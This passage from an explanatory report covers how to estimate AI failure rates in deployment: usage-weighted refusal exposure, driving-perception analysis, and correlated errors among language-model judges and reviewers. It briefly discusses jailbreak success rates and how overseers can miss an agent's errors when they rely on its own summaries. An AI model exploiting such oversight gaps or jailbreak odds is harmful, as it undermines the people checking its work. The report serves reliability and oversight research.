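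For images, however, nobody can carry out the four steps as described, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, a square has 62,500 cells and an eight-dimensional space has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. The underwater vehicle's images have 196,608 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. Both papers therefore use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers (eight for the vehicle), and estimate the profile from those numbers. This makes the profile easier to estimate but does not reduce the number of cells to test, since robustness concerns changes to the pixels.

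Zhao and colleagues tested only the most common cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. They suggest testing enough cells to cover perhaps 99% of the profile and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This is cautious, but with 99% coverage the estimated failure rate can never fall below 1%, so the method can't show that a model fails as rarely as once in a million inputs.

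Dong and colleagues instead pick random images from the dataset, test small changes to each, and weight the results by each image's estimated frequency. This appears to count frequency twice, because common images already make up most of the sample if the dataset follows the profile, as the method assumes. If two kinds of image made up 90% and 10% of the dataset, the first would get nearly 99% of the weight. The resulting bound also ignores any error in the estimated profile.

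The dataset often doesn't follow the profile, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of training images for each class. Dong and colleagues recommend building the profile from separate operational data. Those data need no labels, so a company can collect far more of them than it could afford to label.

### Harmful requests in WildChat

With a handful of broad categories, the basic formula also works for chatbots. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that government regulations or company policies treat as risky, and weighted them by how common each type of request is in WildChat:

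$$\text{exposure}_i=(1-\text{refusal rate}_i)\times \text{prevalence}_i$$

The next table gives the results for Claude 3 Haiku. It uses the values from the paper's appendix because a table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content. The models date from 2024, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't measure current systems.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Requests answered per million queries |
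|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the exposures differ almost tenfold. Yu and colleagues add that their reweighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but adding up the categories can change the ranking.

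Claude 3 Opus refuses a larger share of requests than the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on the unweighted average over the four categories (85.1% versus 82.9%), but a smaller share of sexual requests (68.8% versus 80.2%). Its total exposure is higher, at about 20,000 requests per million queries versus about 13,700 for Llama. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models Yu and colleagues list, 10 change order when ranked by total exposure instead of average refusal rate. Most pairs keep their order because models that refuse more in one category usually refuse more in the others.

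Sexual content receives 86% of the total weight and self-harm less than 1%, so the weighted ranking depends mostly on refusals of sexual requests. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad each kind of failure is, which frequency weights don't measure.

The calculation also combines a failure rate from one source with a share from another, which works only if both describe the same inputs. Language models wrote most of the AIR prompts and people reviewed them, so real requests in the same category may be quite different. Yu and colleagues cite research which found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both operational planning and role-play in stories. A model might rightly refuse the first and answer the second, in which case some of the "exposure" in the table does not represent failures.

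A newer example in the paper covers how chatbots available in 2026 respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5% of their responses. Yu and colleagues estimate that gpt-5.6-sol has about 46,200 such conversations a month and claude-sonnet-5 about 2,300. The estimates differ mainly because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%. On those figures, gpt-5.6-sol gives about 5,800 inadequate responses a month and claude-sonnet-5 about 290. A regulator needs these totals to decide where to look first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs only the rates, which are equal.

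### Deployment-weighted benchmark scores

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes the same correction for benchmarks in general. Many benchmarks cover several domains, such as school subjects or types of task, and report a plain average. Gans would replace it with

$$S^{\text{dep}}(m)=\sum_d \omega_d\, s_d(m)$$

where *s_d(m)* is the score of model *m* in domain *d* and *ω_d* is that domain's share of actual use, which a company could estimate from its logs. One model would get several such scores, for example one for consumer chat, one for office work and one for coding. Gans would also publish the ordinary average and a measure of how much the domains differ, such as the score of the domain at the tenth percentile.

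The argument for weighting starts from a bridge with two kinds of span, 2 metres and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In Gans's model the supports are tasks for which an AI system knows the answer, the spans are gaps in its knowledge, and the expected error grows with the length of the gap. If the lengths have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average gap a user experiences is

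$$\mu\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

When the known tasks are placed at random, the standard deviation equals the mean and the bracket equals 2. Users then experience twice the average error measured by a benchmark with one test per gap. Gans concludes that organisations relying on such benchmarks will adopt some systems that disappoint their staff.

The factor of two depends on the assumption that people's tasks are spread evenly over all possible tasks. In practice, many people ask about popular subjects, and developers have the most training data for those. Users may therefore experience fewer errors than an evenly weighted benchmark suggests, as in the MNIST result above. The formula for the deployment-weighted score is right in either case, but a company has to use its own data to find out whether the weighting raises or lowers the score.

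### Errors and changes in the weights

A usage log reflects the requests of the people who produced it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has sampling bias, which can reverse the ranking of Opus and Llama. Sexual requests make up 5.93% of WildChat queries, but probably a far smaller share of an office assistant's. If that share is below about 0.4% and the other shares stay the same, Opus has the lower exposure, as in the original order, and a company that relied on WildChat's weights would choose the wrong model for its office.

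Even a representative log goes out of date. If only the shares change, the company can put the new ones into the formula and keep its old failure rates. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile while the system runs and using a statistical test to detect sudden changes. Whatever the mix, the overall rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst context, which is 10% for the refund tool. That limit no longer holds when customers start to send a kind of claim that the test set did not include, because its failure rate is unknown.

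A system that changes its own inputs is harder to correct for. According to the hazard analysis by Dong and colleagues, a misclassified object can lead to erratic navigation in the underwater vehicle. The camera may then capture the next objects from unusual angles, at which the model could be more likely to fail again. The definition of misclassification per random input rules this out because it treats successive inputs as independent. The shares *p_i* in such a system depend on the model, so an engineer who installs a new model cannot simply reuse the profile recorded with the old one.

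People's reactions have a similar effect. Suppose the staff at shop A notice that the tool has trouble with partial returns and start to handle those claims themselves. The failure rate in the tool's log falls from 2.7% to 0.9%, though the model hasn't changed. If a manager takes this as proof that the tool has improved and sends all claims back to it, the rate will return to 2.7%. Gans also describes the opposite mistake, in which workers avoid tasks at which a model once failed and so may never discover that a later version can do them.

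### Inputs that attackers choose

This method does not work at all for attacks, because attackers look for inputs that fail. A company can use an average over ordinary use to predict how often its customers will run into an error by chance, but the risk from an attacker depends on whether any failing input exists and how much effort it takes to find one.

Suppose one input in a million within a cell makes a classifier fail, and the cell accounts for 1% of use. The cell adds only 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate. But an attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it repeatedly and make the classifier fail every time. Dong and colleagues chose to measure the proportion of failing inputs in a cell rather than whether any exist, because they hold that every practical application accepts some risk. This is reasonable for camera noise and other random variation, but a low proportion offers little reassurance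 against an attacker who searches for failing inputs.

An attacker can sometimes find a request that works with little effort. In the copyright example from the previous section, 0.6% of requests succeeded when testers put them into known jailbreak templates. If each attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a careful attacker learns from failures. After one success, the attacker can also reuse the wording or post it online.

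An analyst can treat attacks as a separate context with its own share *a* and failure rate:

$$\lambda=(1-a)\,\lambda_{\text{ordinary}}+a\,\lambda_{\text{attack}}$$

Yu and colleagues did something similar when they used the 1% of WildChat conversations that contain well-known jailbreak wording. The sum is correct for the period when both numbers were measured, but it is a poor forecast because a new jailbreak that works raises *λ*_attack at once, and then raises *a* as more people try it. Searching for known wording also misses uncatalogued attacks.

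Most safety benchmarks have the same limitation. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test known kinds of failure with predetermined triggers. Only 33 address risks that researchers expect but do not yet understand well, for example by searching automatically for new jailbreaks. A low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks shows mainly that those attacks no longer work.

Gans recommends reporting targeted safety tests separately instead of mixing them into an average, which makes particular sense for attacks. The most useful figure is the share of harmful goals that skilled testers achieve within a stated number of attempts, reported along with what they knew about the system. We can't get the weight needed to turn this figure into a yearly rate of harm from usage logs, because the weight depends on how many people attack the system and how hard they try.

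## How a wrong output becomes a system failure

With the right weights, an analyst can estimate how often a component makes errors in use, but many of those errors don't affect the system. An error in a car's camera model does damage only if it changes what the car does, happens when that change matters, and lasts too long for the car to recover. If the model labels a parked van as a truck, the car brakes anyway. If the model misses the van from 200 metres away, the car can still brake later, and if it misses the van in a single frame, it may detect the van a fraction of a second later.

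In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe the same effect in control software that sometimes finishes a calculation too late. A late result may hardly matter while a car drives steadily but matter a great deal in a manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections.

### Five chances to see an obstacle

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, calculate the safety of an automated braking system from separate studies of its perception and of the conditions it drives in. The car approaches an obstacle, and its camera takes *k* frames before the remaining distance is too short for braking. The car avoids the obstacle if it detects it in at least one of those frames, so the expected number of collisions is

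$$\mathbb{E}[\text{collisions}]=P(\text{all } k \text{ frames missed})\times \mathbb{E}[\text{obstacles}]$$

Engineers can estimate the first factor by testing the perception system and the second from statistics about the operational design domain. After a software update, they need to repeat only the perception tests.

The miss rate per frame does not determine the first factor. Suppose a camera model misses an obstacle in 5% of frames, the car gets five frames of each obstacle, and it meets one obstacle every 100 kilometres.

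| How the misses are related | Chance of missing all five frames | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one miss per obstacle | 0 | No collisions |
| Independent | 3 in 10 million | 320 million km |
| 1% of obstacles invisible in every frame, other misses independent | 1% | 10,000 km |
| All misses fall on the same obstacles | 5% | 2,000 km |

The first row shows why independence is not the theoretical best case, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues note. The third row matters more in practice. A model may fail to recognise an overturned truck in every frame, however many frames it gets. Even if only one obstacle in 100,000 is missed in this way, such obstacles cause about 30 times as many collisions as independent misses would. Testers therefore have to record whole approaches to an obstacle, because unrelated images can't show which misses occur together. The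 same problem arises when several sensors observe the same obstacle at once.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues also distinguish between sufficient and necessary conditions on a component. The vehicle is safe if the component meets a sufficient condition, and unsafe if it violates a necessary one. Suppose the safety target allows the car to hit one obstacle in 10,000, and the car needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. The camera model meets a sufficient condition if it detects all but one in 10,000 obstacles before the car is 50 metres away, and a necessary condition if it does so before the car is 30 metres away. A model that violates the necessary condition cannot meet the target on any road, so the manufacturer can reject it without building a car around it. A model that meets only the necessary condition needs a closer analysis that includes how often the road is wet.

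### From a confusion matrix to the probability that a rule holds

The braking example has only one kind of error and one action. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) handles several of each. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a model gives each label to each true class. In its example, a car drives towards a stretch of sidewalk where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing.

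| Label from the model | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method then takes five steps.

1. **List the states.** The road has 65 cells, and the state of the car is its cell and its speed. The sidewalk is next to cell 57.
2. **Write down the rules.** If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. If there is none, it must not stop there. It must never stop earlier. Badithela and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen.
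3. **Look up the controller's response.** For "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that ends with a stop in cell 56. For "other object", it slows the car to a speed of one cell per step, and for "nothing" it speeds up to the maximum. The speed can change by only one unit per step.
4. **Build a Markov chain**, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. For each state and each label, the algorithm finds the state to which the controller's response leads and adds the label's probability to that transition.
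5. **Compute the probability that the rules hold.** A program called a model checker does this by adding up the paths through the chain that satisfy them.

Harmless errors drop out in the fourth step, because two labels that lead to the same next state simply add their probabilities. A car that starts at speed 10, for instance, has to slow down at each of the next ten steps to stop in cell 56. In the first nine steps, "other object" works as well as "pedestrian", because the car slows down for both. Only the last step requires the correct label. The probability of stopping for a pedestrian is therefore

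$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9}\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx 0.089$$

The paper gives 0.895, which is ten times too high. If every wrong label prevented the stop, the probability of stopping would be only 1.7%. A car with the same confusion matrix but limited to one cell per step can stop in a single step, so only one label matters. The car stops for the pedestrian with a probability of 10/15, or 67%.

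The calculation treats each label as an independent draw from the matrix. In the braking example, independence gave a much lower risk than misses that coincide, but here it gives a higher risk. If the model kept the same label throughout an approach, the fast car would stop for 67% of pedestrians instead of 9%. Errors that coincide raise the risk when a system needs only one correct output out of many, but lower it when the system needs an unbroken run of correct outputs.

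Badithela and colleagues also varied the model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians who get that label. Developers usually have to trade one for the other, and those working on safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. In the example, favouring recall at the expense of precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to drive on when there was none, and neither this nor favouring precision satisfied all the rules.

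The next table applies their formulas to the car that moves one cell per step, with invented values for precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 60% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| High precision | 90% | 60% | 60% | 97% |

If pedestrians are present on fewer than 47% of approaches, the high-precision model breaks the rules less often. Few people would choose it, though, because it drives past four times as many pedestrians. The method gives the probability of breaking each rule, but someone still has to decide how much worse breaking one rule is than breaking another.

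### An aircraft that steers by camera

The pedestrian in that example never moves, and the car's actions don't affect the model's accuracy. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system in which the vehicle's actions do affect accuracy. The system guides an aircraft along a taxiway using a neural network called TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera image. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. After a wrong turn, the camera takes images from a new position, where the network may be more or less accurate.

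The researchers sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, and measured the network's confusion matrices on 11,108 images. These matrices replace both the camera and the network in their Markov chain. Because the matrices give separate error rates for each true position or heading, the chain can represent a system that changes its own inputs, which it could not do with a single average error rate. A model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line, and so leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line.

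The network classifies the position correctly in 62% of the images and the heading correctly in 70%. The published matrices and controller let us trace the effect of its errors. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight.

- In 43% of cases, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.
- In 39% of cases, the controller steers the wrong way. In most of the others, two errors cancel out: the network places the aircraft to the right of the line but heading left, so the controller goes straight on, as it should.
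- In about 1% of cases, the aircraft turns too far within the first two decisions. This takes two turns in the same direction, and after the first one the controller usually corrects itself or goes straight on.

Nearly all of that 1% comes from wrong turns to the right. When the aircraft is heading right, the network classifies its heading as left in 10.7% of images, and the controller may then steer even further right. The network never made the opposite mistake in 2,101 images, a difference that its overall accuracy of 70% does not show.

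Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks each image while the system is operating. They had extracted rules from neuron activity in the network's later layers to predict errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts. The guard accepted 82% of the images.

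| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right-hand heading read as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Aircraft turns too far within two decisions | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The guard removes a fifth of the heading errors but more than half of the risk of turning too far, because it catches many of the errors that lead to a second wrong turn. The last row again follows from the published matrices. In the researchers' own calculations, the guard lowers the probability of breaking either rule.

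These percentages describe a coarse model with three possible headings, and a real aircraft would not swing past 35 degrees after two decisions. They also assume that successive images are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of aborting is very small. If every image has the same independent chance of rejection, the probability is about 3 in 100 million per decision with ten attempts, the limit in their published code. But in fog, the guard might reject all ten images. Low sun could also make the network misread the heading several times in a row, and the model would then underestimate how often the aircraft turns too far.

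### How long an error lasts

The Markov chains in both studies have no memory of earlier errors, so they cannot represent glare that lasts for ten frames unless glare is one of their states. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, include duration in the description of an error. STEAM, the "SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model", refines the cause-and-effect model in the ISO standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It describes sequences of errors, and a *hazardous error pattern* specifies which sequences can make the vehicle behave dangerously. MoSAFE is the method for finding these patterns.

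In the main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) approaches a stopped vehicle and would normally brake gently for 15 seconds. If the car no longer detects the vehicle, it stops braking and may accelerate. Once it detects the vehicle again, it brakes harder to make up for the lost braking time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how long the interruptions have to last in total before a crash of each severity becomes possible.

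| Total interruption of braking | Worst possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Up to 5.3 m/s | S0 (lowest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Up to 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Up to 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | Up to 15 m/s | S3 (highest) |

The effect also depends on when the interruptions occur. In one case, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, and so does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. The table assumes the worst timing, so its limit is cautious. At ten frames a second, missed frames cannot cause a crash if the model misses fewer than 19 of the 150, whatever their order.

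A camera model that misses the obstacle in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame, would reach 19 misses in about 2 of every 10,000 approaches. If all its misses fell on the same obstacles, it would reach 19 misses in 500 of every 10,000.

MoSAFE finds such limits by working backwards through the car's software. The analyst starts with the dangerous behaviour, here interrupted braking, and asks which inputs to the driving software would cause it, then which outputs of the object detector would lead to those inputs. A tracker between the two keeps reporting an object for a few frames after the detector loses it, so short gaps never reach the driving software. The analysis stops at the detector because nobody can inspect a neural network's logic in this way. Engineers instead have to measure how often the detector produces the hazardous pattern of outputs. The limit on that frequency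 is a sufficient condition of the kind Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete self-driving program in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that the car would be safe with up to 16 missed frames in a row. They then made the detector miss between 23 and 27 frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because, in the model, the car accelerated as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the obstacle. A hundred runs without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of up to 3%, but the crash rate clearly rises steeply between 23 and 27 missed frames, so an additional missed frame matters much more in this range than below it.

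Xu and colleagues set similar limits on late calculations, such as no more than three in a row, or at least *m* of any *k* consecutive calculations on time. They calculate how far the system can stray from its ideal path under any sequence that respects the limit. Because the result covers every permitted sequence, it does not depend on whether errors are independent. But someone still has to show that the software stays within the limit.

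### Why these methods rarely fit language-model agents

All of these calculations need a known set of states, a controller that responds to each output in a known way, and a rule that someone can check. An agent built on a language model rarely provides them.

The car in the pedestrian example has 65 possible cells and 11 possible speeds, which makes 715 combinations. An agent's state includes all the text it has read and every file it has changed. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a text of 1,000 fragments can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

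An agent also has no separate controller. The same language model reads a customer's email and decides what to do about it, so we cannot predict its actions from a table of its reading errors alone. For a related reason, Czarnecki and Kuwajima exclude driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks. The parts of such a system exchange internal representations that people cannot read, so engineers cannot specify what each part must provide to the next. Agents are easier to follow in one respect, since they issue their commands as readable text. Badithela and colleagues can extend their algorithm to a controller that acts at random, as long as the probabilities are known. An agent's probabilities can change with anything in the text it has read, which is a bigger obstacle than the randomness itself.

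The rule for the car only requires checking whether it stopped in cell 56, but reviewers must judge whether an agent has settled a complaint fairly, and two of them may disagree.

The refund tool from the earlier sections does meet the requirements. Its model labels a claim, ordinary software pays or refuses, and a program can check whether the company has paid twice for the same item. An analyst could draw its Markov chain on a sheet of paper. Suppose the company replaces the tool with an agent that can also write to customers, interpret the returns policy and offer partial refunds. The analyst could still sort the agent's work into broad stages, such as "evidence checked" and "offer made", and estimate from logs how often it moves from one to another. But an agent that misread the order number at the start is more likely to make a wrong offer than one that read it correctly, even if both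 are at the same stage. A chain built from these stages would assign both the same probability of a wrong offer, so its estimate of how often the agent fails could be badly wrong.

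## Redundant components and shared errors

A company that cannot calculate how an agent's errors develop can still add a second component to catch them. If the first component makes an error with probability *p*, and the check misses a fraction *m* of those errors, the probability that an error gets through is

$$p_{\text{system}}=p\times m$$

Suppose the refund tool wrongly approves 1% of claims, and a second model reviews every approval. If the reviewer misses one in ten of the wrong approvals (*m* = 0.1), the company still wrongly pays 0.1% of claims. But we can't take *m* from the reviewer's error rate on an ordinary test set, because *m* covers only the claims that the first model got wrong. Those claims are probably harder than average for the reviewer too. If it misses 60% of them, the rate of wrong payments falls only to 0.6%.

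### A vote among three sensors

The designers of a car with two sensors have to choose between two risks. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, one false detection stops the car on a clear road. If both have to agree, the car won't brake for a pedestrian that one sensor misses. With three sensors and a rule that any two can trigger the brakes, a single sensor's error can't cause a false stop or prevent a necessary one.

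The vote misses a pedestrian only if at least two sensors do. Let the sensors miss with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, independently of each other. Adding the three ways in which exactly two miss to the one in which all three miss gives

$$p_1p_2(1-p_3)+p_1p_3(1-p_2)+p_2p_3(1-p_1)+p_1p_2p_3$$

which simplifies to

$$p_{\text{vote}}=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3$$

For three equally good sensors this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

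Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use this formula to explain the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away. In their illustrative example, a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still fail one day, so they estimate each probability as

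$$\hat p=\frac{\text{misses}+1}{\text{encounters}+2}$$

This is the average that results from treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the vote formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one missed pedestrian in 91,000.

Engineers who tested the complete system as a black box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately takes a hundredth of the data, but only if they fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this independence for a first analysis.

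### How a few shared failures undo the gain

The average of the three estimates is about 0.002. Suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that makes all three fail at once. These shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁴, about nine times the independent estimate for the whole vote. The vote cannot catch them, and better sensors would not help much unless the improvement also reduced the shared failures.

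The test in the example would probably miss the problem, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. Werling and colleagues mention models with a parameter for the shared fraction, but note that rare failures provide little data for estimating it.

Another way to describe shared failures is by their correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if two components fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For rare failures, *ρ* is roughly the probability that the second sensor fails when the first has failed, as Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider a system that fails only if both of its components fail:

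$$p_{\text{system}}\approx \rho p+p^2$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, the second component can't lower the failure rate by more than a factor of about 100, however reliable both components are. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that showing the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The hundredfold saving in the BMW example is therefore real only if engineers have some other reason to believe the components fail independently.

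Werling and colleagues suggest two such reasons, different types of sensor and separate training data. Gottschalk and colleagues tested the effect of separate data on small neural networks that recognised letters or objects in images. The errors of two networks had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each learned from different images. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. But both networks in a pair received the same test images and made far more errors than a car's sensors should, so a camera and a radar may well share fewer failures than these networks did.

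### Modelling the shared causes

The BMW framework includes a step for such causes, called dependent performance analysis. Engineers first run experiments to find which conditions affect each sensor. They then draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery. An analyst who treats detection and braking as independent will underestimate the risk, because late detection and long stopping distances tend to occur together.

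If engineers have enough joint data, they can fit a distribution to all the conditions together. Otherwise they add the common cause to the graph, split the test data by that cause and estimate a failure rate for each group. In an invented example, 2% of encounters take place in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, compared with 0.1% in other weather. The example assumes that the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

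| Weather | Share of encounters | One sensor misses | Vote misses | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 2% | 5% | 0.73% | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Other | 98% | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.03 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **All** | | **0.2%** | | **1.5 × 10⁻⁴** |

The total is more than 12 times the figure calculated from the average miss rate of 0.2% alone, although the correlation between two sensors is only about 0.024. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same structure for a vote among nine AI workers, with a hidden "shared failure" state in place of the rain.

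When nobody can name the causes, analysts can use a beta-binomial model. It treats the difficulty of each encounter as random. Every encounter has its own failure probability *P*, which the model draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The sensors then fail independently with that probability, so the vote fails with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[3P^2-2P^3]$$

The correlation is higher when *P* varies more between encounters. Nicola and Goyal proposed the model in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (1990) for programs written in several versions. Berk and colleagues applied it to car sensors, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied it to votes among language-model answers. The next table shows the model's results for three sensors that each miss 0.2% of pedestrians.

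| Correlation | Vote misses | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| 0.05 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 24 times |
| 0.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 45 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 140 times |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 170 times, no better than one sensor |

At a correlation of 0.05, the beta-binomial model gives a failure rate almost three times the rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the earlier example, where 5% of failures hit all three sensors. The correlation between any two sensors is nearly the same in both cases, but in the beta-binomial model most shared failures affect only two sensors, and any of the three possible pairs can outvote the remaining sensor. Knowing how often pairs of sensors fail together is therefore not enough to calculate the risk that the vote fails.

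### When one model checks another

Companies often use a second language model to review the first one's work, or take a vote among several. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such models share errors. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

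For two models that each err 8% of the time, this correlation means that the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 8% if they were independent. A vote among three independent models would err in 1.8% of cases. The real vote erred in 6.7%, only about a sixth less often than a single model. A reviewer that sees the first model's reasoning may do better or worse than one that answers from scratch, so a company has to measure *m* in the arrangement it plans to use.

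Using models from different companies did not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between those of three of Google's Gemini models. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the vote from 90% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% of the three-model vote.

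*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 71 older models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. A model reviewing another model's work is therefore likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

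Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject computer code, factual claims and other items. Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced the loss from wrong decisions. They assumed that a hidden score underlies each vote, and estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of models from different families. This measure is not directly comparable with the correlations above. At that value, even with an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 14% of cases.

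Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is less likely to explain errors on questions of law, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%.

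The voting rule still matters. If a wrong approval costs far more than a wrong refusal, a company can require more votes for approval. Li and Hai found that setting the vote threshold based on the cost of each error, while allowing for correlation, reduced the expected loss by about 16% compared with a simple majority. More than four fifths of that reduction came from considering the costs.

### A person who approves actions

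The same formula applies when a person approves an agent's actions, with *m* as the share of wrong actions that the person lets through. None of these studies measured that share. Kohli reports that human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, compared with about two for the nine models. This suggests that people share fewer errors with each other than the models do, but the annotators were labelling sentences, and the result may not hold for people approving hundreds of refunds a day.

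Reviewers also lose much of their independence from the agent if they rely on its own account. Suppose an agent misreads an order number and then writes a tidy summary of the wrong order. However careful reviewers are, they can't notice the error unless they look beyond the summary, for example by opening the original email. The company can estimate *m* by mixing requests known to be wrong in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer approves. It should base those requests on errors the agent has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

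### Failures that spread from agent to agent

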